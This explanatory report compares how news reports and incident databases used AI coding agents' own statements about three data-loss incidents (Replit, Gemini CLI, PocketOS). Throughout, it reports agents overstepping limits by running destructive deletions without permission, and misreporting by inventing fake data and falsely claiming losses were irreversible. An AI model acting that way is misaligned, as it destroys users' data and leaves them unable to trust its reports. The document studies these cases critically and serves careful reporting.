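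Replit's response is easier to assess because Masad announced it, but an announcement doesn't show how well the changes work. Readers could partly check Google's response in Gemini CLI's code, which is public on GitHub. If Gupta's commands sent files to the wrong place in the July 2025 version but not in later ones, the code changes between them would show what fixed the problem, and perhaps whether the person who made the fix was responding to issue 4586.

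## How did news reports and incident databases use the agents' statements?

Reporters had no log from Replit and no public explanation from Google, so they relied mainly on what Lemkin and Gupta had posted online. The agents' messages were the most quotable part of those posts. Many articles used the messages as evidence of what had happened, and some of the claims the articles repeated were false.

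### Ten reports compared

The ten reports in the table are not a representative sample, so they can't show how the press as a whole covered the two cases. They range from The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), which referred cautiously to "what appear to be Replit messages", to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it*, which repeated the agent's rollback claim as fact. For undated pages, the table gives an approximate date or the earliest date that fits their contents.

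| Report | Date in 2025 | Words for the agent's statements | Is "panicked" given as a cause? | Does it report the recovery? | Sources beyond the user's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Register | About July 21 | "admitted" | No | Yes | Asked Replit for comment |
| Tom's Hardware | July 20 or later | "admitted", "lied" (in quotation marks) | In a subheading, in quotation marks | No | Masad's post |
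| The Stack | July 20 or later | "claiming" | Only as the agent's claim | No, but it shows that a rollback should have worked | Masad's post and Replit's guide |
| Analytics India Magazine | July 20 or later | "acknowledged", "admitted", "lies" | As the agent's admission | No, it calls the deletion irreversible | Masad's post |
| heise online | July 22 or later | "admits", "confirmed" | Only in the agent's quoted words | Yes, it says a backup could be imported | Masad's post and Replit's blog |
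| Fortune | July 23 | "admitted", "appeared to mislead" | As the agent's admission | Yes | Comments from Lemkin, Masad's post |
| Hackaday | July 23 | "reported", "said" | No, it blames the command | No, it says everything was lost | None cited for the deletion |
| SFist | July 26 | "admitting" | In the headline | It reports that Replit blamed "hallucination" for the rollback claim | Masad's post and a PCMag report |
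| Mashable (Gemini CLI) | July 25 | "admitted" | Does not apply | No | Contacted Gupta and Google |
| WinBuzzer (Gemini CLI) | July 25 or later | "confession", "admission" | Does not apply | No | None cited for the file loss |

Seven of the ten used the verb "admit", which implies that the statement is true. The verb was reasonable for the deletion of Lemkin's database, which Masad had confirmed. But Mashable, in the passage that Slashdot reproduced, also wrote that Gemini "admitted the files were gone", which was wrong because Gupta later found them on his C: drive.

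The verb "admit" can also cover several claims at once. Fortune wrote that the agent admitted using commands without permission, breaking Lemkin's instructions and panicking over the empty results. Replit's logs could confirm the commands, and the project's instruction file could confirm the violation, but neither could confirm the panic. The Stack avoided the problem by writing that the agent was "claiming" it had panicked. BGR went furthest in treating the panic as fact, writing in its headline that the agent deleted the database "Because It Panicked".

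Tom's Hardware wrote that "despite its apparent dishonesty", the agent admitted its errors when pushed. Reporters seem to have trusted the agent more when it blamed itself than when it defended itself. But the agent was also blaming itself when it made its most damaging false statement, telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database.

Some reports also called the agent "Replit", as Lemkin did in his posts. A reader could then mistake "Replit admitted" for a statement from the company and think the company had accepted the agent's whole account. The Register wrote that "the service admitted to" a catastrophic error, then noted at the end that it had asked Replit for comment and that the company's social media accounts hadn't addressed Lemkin's posts.

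One of the clearest objections to "panicked" came from two commenters on the Tom's Hardware article. One, -Fran-, asked how an AI could panic or make an error of judgment. edzieba answered that it couldn't, and that a model asked for its reasons produces a plausible excuse from its training text. The research supports a less certain answer than edzieba's, but none of the ten articles raised the question so directly.

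The Stack did the most useful checking of the ten, because it compared the agent's rollback claim with Replit's public guide. Fortune got comments from Lemkin, but its opening sentence called him a software engineer, which obscures the important fact that he wasn't writing the code and depended on the agent to tell him what had happened to it.

### The claim of permanent loss

Lemkin posted no later than July 19, before any of the ten reports appeared, that the rollback had worked. Hackaday nevertheless wrote on July 23 that Replit "had no rollback features" and that "Everything was lost." Fortune reported the recovery the same day. Hackaday may have relied on Lemkin's earlier thread about the deletion, where he repeated the agent's claim, and not seen his later post.

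Analytics India Magazine made a more serious mistake when it wrote that "The AI's own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion". The article cites only Lemkin's screenshots, which showed chat messages written by the agent, not a log from the database or Replit's servers. Calling these messages logs made the agent's false claim that the deletion was irreversible look like a technical record.

The article's headline says the agent lied about the deletion, but the article presents as fact the agent's false claim that there was no rollback option. AI-drafted takeaways at the top of the page repeat the claim. The article also lists "one-click restore from backups" among Replit's improvements but doesn't address whether Lemkin could have used it. The page now links to the magazine's later story about Replit's safer databases, but it still contains the error.

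The same error appears in the OECD's incident monitor, a database that automatically collects and classifies AI incidents from news reports. The summary in its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, mentions "significant data loss", and the explanation of why the monitor classed the case as an incident calls the loss "permanent".

The monitor labels both passages as AI-generated and warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views. It isn't clear where the word "permanent" came from. The model could have taken it from an article like Hackaday's, or inferred it from "deleted".

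The classification may still be right, because the passage also cites disruption to business operations, and Lemkin lost access to his data for up to a day. But a researcher using the entry to count cases of permanent data loss would wrongly include this one.

### The claim of a cover-up after the deletion

Lemkin's complaint that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data" described its conduct before he discovered the deletion. Several later accounts instead described the agent as covering up the deletion.

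The Register reported the events in the correct order, placing the complaint about fake data before the deletion. It listed the 4,000 fictional people separately, among "other errors". heise online also put the fake data first, writing that the agent had "initially" lied and that the situation then escalated to the empty database.

Tom's Hardware gave the events in the right order in the body of its article, but its opening is confusing. The first sentence reports the deletion, and the second says that the agent "apparently tried to cover up its misdemeanors". Gil also opened with an agent that deleted the database "and then tried to cover it up", although he later dated the creation of the invented people to Day 4. News articles usually begin with the most serious event, so a reader can easily mistake the order of the sentences for the order of events.

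Replit's agent probably invented the people before it deleted the data, so they couldn't have been an attempt to hide the deletion. SFist's headline explicitly gives the opposite order, in which the agent panicked, deleted the data and "then" hallucinated a cover-up. The OECD's entry on Replit also describes the agent as fabricating data "to cover up the error".

These writers had some basis for the phrase, because Lemkin himself accused the agent of hiding the deletion, though only the agent's chat messages support that accusation. The difference matters in judging how dangerous the agent was, because destroying real records and then inventing others to hide the loss would suggest a much more deliberate effort than filling a broken app with made-up users.

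TechTarget attributed the accusation more carefully, saying in its summary that the agent lied about the deletion "according to one user".

### The claim that the files overwrote one another

Coverage of Gemini CLI turned a guess into a fact in only a few steps.

| Text | What it says about the new folder | What it says about the files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI's last message | The command to create it "likely failed silently" | They are in an unknown location, and the loss is irreversible |
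| Gupta's AI-assisted page | The command "almost certainly failed" | Each file overwrote the one before it |
| WinBuzzer | "the folder was never created" | All but the last file "permanently deleted" |
| AI Incident Database | The command failed, and the tool "allegedly" carried on as if the folder existed | The moves overwrote all but one file |
| Gupta's later comment | Nothing in the quoted text | He found his files on the C: drive |

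WinBuzzer first attributed the explanation of the `move` command to "Gupta's technical analysis", but two sentences later it stated the permanent deletion without attribution. It called Gupta's page a "detailed post-mortem" but left out his warnings that he lacked expertise and had help from the AI. With those warnings, readers would have known that the explanation still needed testing.

Mashable kept the attribution, writing that only the last file survived, "the blog post explains". This is better than omitting it, but "explains" still suggests that the explanation is correct, and "argues" would have been more accurate.

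Mashable also tried to check the story by contacting Gupta through an X profile that matched his GitHub account and asking Google for comment. Google hadn't answered by publication. Neither step could have tested the overwriting theory. Testing it required running the commands on a Windows computer or searching for the missing files.

It would be unfair to blame either outlet for leaving out Gupta's later comment, which disproved the theory they had presented. The published accounts don't give the comment's date, and he may not have found the files until after both articles appeared. But the outlets can fairly be faulted for presenting an untested theory too confidently.

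### How the incident databases handled the cases

The AI Incident Database has named editors and words its entries more cautiously than the OECD's monitor. In the title of its Gemini CLI entry, the tool "Reportedly" deleted files, and the description uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" for most of what followed. The editor's notes link to the transcript of the session and to Gupta's bug report, through which readers can find Gupta's correction.

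This wording shows that the editors hadn't verified the story, but not which parts are weakest. The entry includes the overwriting and the agent's phrase "irreversible failure", but doesn't mention that the files turned up. The only news report attached to it is WinBuzzer's, so the entry repeats the theory without adding independent evidence.

The same database covers the Replit case better. It lists five reports on the deletion, including the full text of The Register's article, which says that the rollback worked. The entry's title refers to a "Loss of Production Data", but readers can learn from the reports that the loss was temporary.

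The OECD entry on Gemini CLI merges Gupta's file loss with a separate security flaw and attributes both to "improper command validation and hallucinated shell commands". This makes the two appear to have the same cause. But Gupta's case involved no attacker, and the commands he reported were real Windows commands.

The merger also affects the monitor's description of the harm, which includes "Human or fundamental rights", a label that fits stolen data better than misplaced files. A researcher who relied on the entry could therefore count Gupta's case as a privacy violation.

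The monitor's explanation of its classification also cites an article's mention of "a similar incident with another AI coding agent causing data loss" as "reinforcing the significance of the harm". The other agent was probably Replit's, since articles about Gupta's loss often mentioned Lemkin's. If so, the monitor used one supposedly permanent loss to emphasize the harm of another, although both users got their data back.

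### The PocketOS deletion in April 2026

Coverage of a later case shows whether reporters became more cautious. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

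Jer Crane, the founder, made the agent's statement central to his account. He titled his post on X *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane said he asked the agent why it had deleted the database and that it replied with a list of rules it had broken. He called this reply "the agent on the record, in writing".

Better evidence for the deletion comes from Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab confirmed on Railway's behalf, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume. He published the same command as Crane. He also reported that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data back.

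Only some of the claims in the agent's statement could be checked against a record. The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was also used outside the staging environment. A full transcript would show whether it had done either. The agent also wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. This is a claim about its motive, and the missing checks are consistent with it but don't prove it.

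Abdelwahab wrote that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" toward fixing an unrelated problem. Railway could see the request that reached its servers, but not the agent's reasons for sending it. His explanation of those reasons probably came from Crane's post, so it shouldn't count as an independent source.

In its confession, the agent may also have overstated which rules it broke. It quoted a rule against destructive Git commands and then wrote that deleting a volume was "far worse". The deletion plainly fell within the rule's purpose but not its wording, because deleting a volume through Railway is not a Git command. The agent's statement "I violated every principle I was given" is therefore partly its own interpretation.

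Crane's agent had called the deletion "irreversible", but unlike Lemkin, Crane did not depend on his agent to believe that his recent data was gone. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted its backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, but its interface made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane had restored a three-month-old copy and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

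Several headlines still led with the confession, including HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, put the agent's self-criticism where a headline would normally give the cause. Cape Argus (2026) was still quoting Crane's description of the "written confession" on May 6.

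Headlines like these focus on what the agent did, but two features of Railway's service allowed one command to do so much damage. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API that week, which lets users undo a deletion whatever the agent's reason for making it.

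Other outlets were more skeptical than most of the 2025 reports. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* warned that Crane's account relied heavily on the AI's "self-diagnosis" and was therefore "not wholly reliable". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised caution about the details for the same reason, and reported the recovery. The headline of Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* still used the word "confession", but mockingly. Its subheading compared the agent to "obsequious" consumer chatbots.

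Tom's Hardware left Lemkin's successful rollback out of its 2025 article but gave PocketOS's recovery its own story. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway's explanation of how the deletion got past its usual delay. These articles are too few to establish a trend, but they show that reporters could cover a confession without relying on it.

The databases also described the PocketOS deletion differently. The AI Incident Database summary uses "reportedly", notes that Railway helped recover the data, and doesn't mention the confession. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated April 27, is another AI-generated summary and lists "significant data loss" and a "30-hour outage".

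The data was still lost when Crane wrote his post, though Railway later recovered it. The outage figure looks like a misreading. In Crane's post, 30 hours was the time since the deletion, during which Railway had given him no clear answer about recovery. By then, his customers were working again from the three-month-old backup.
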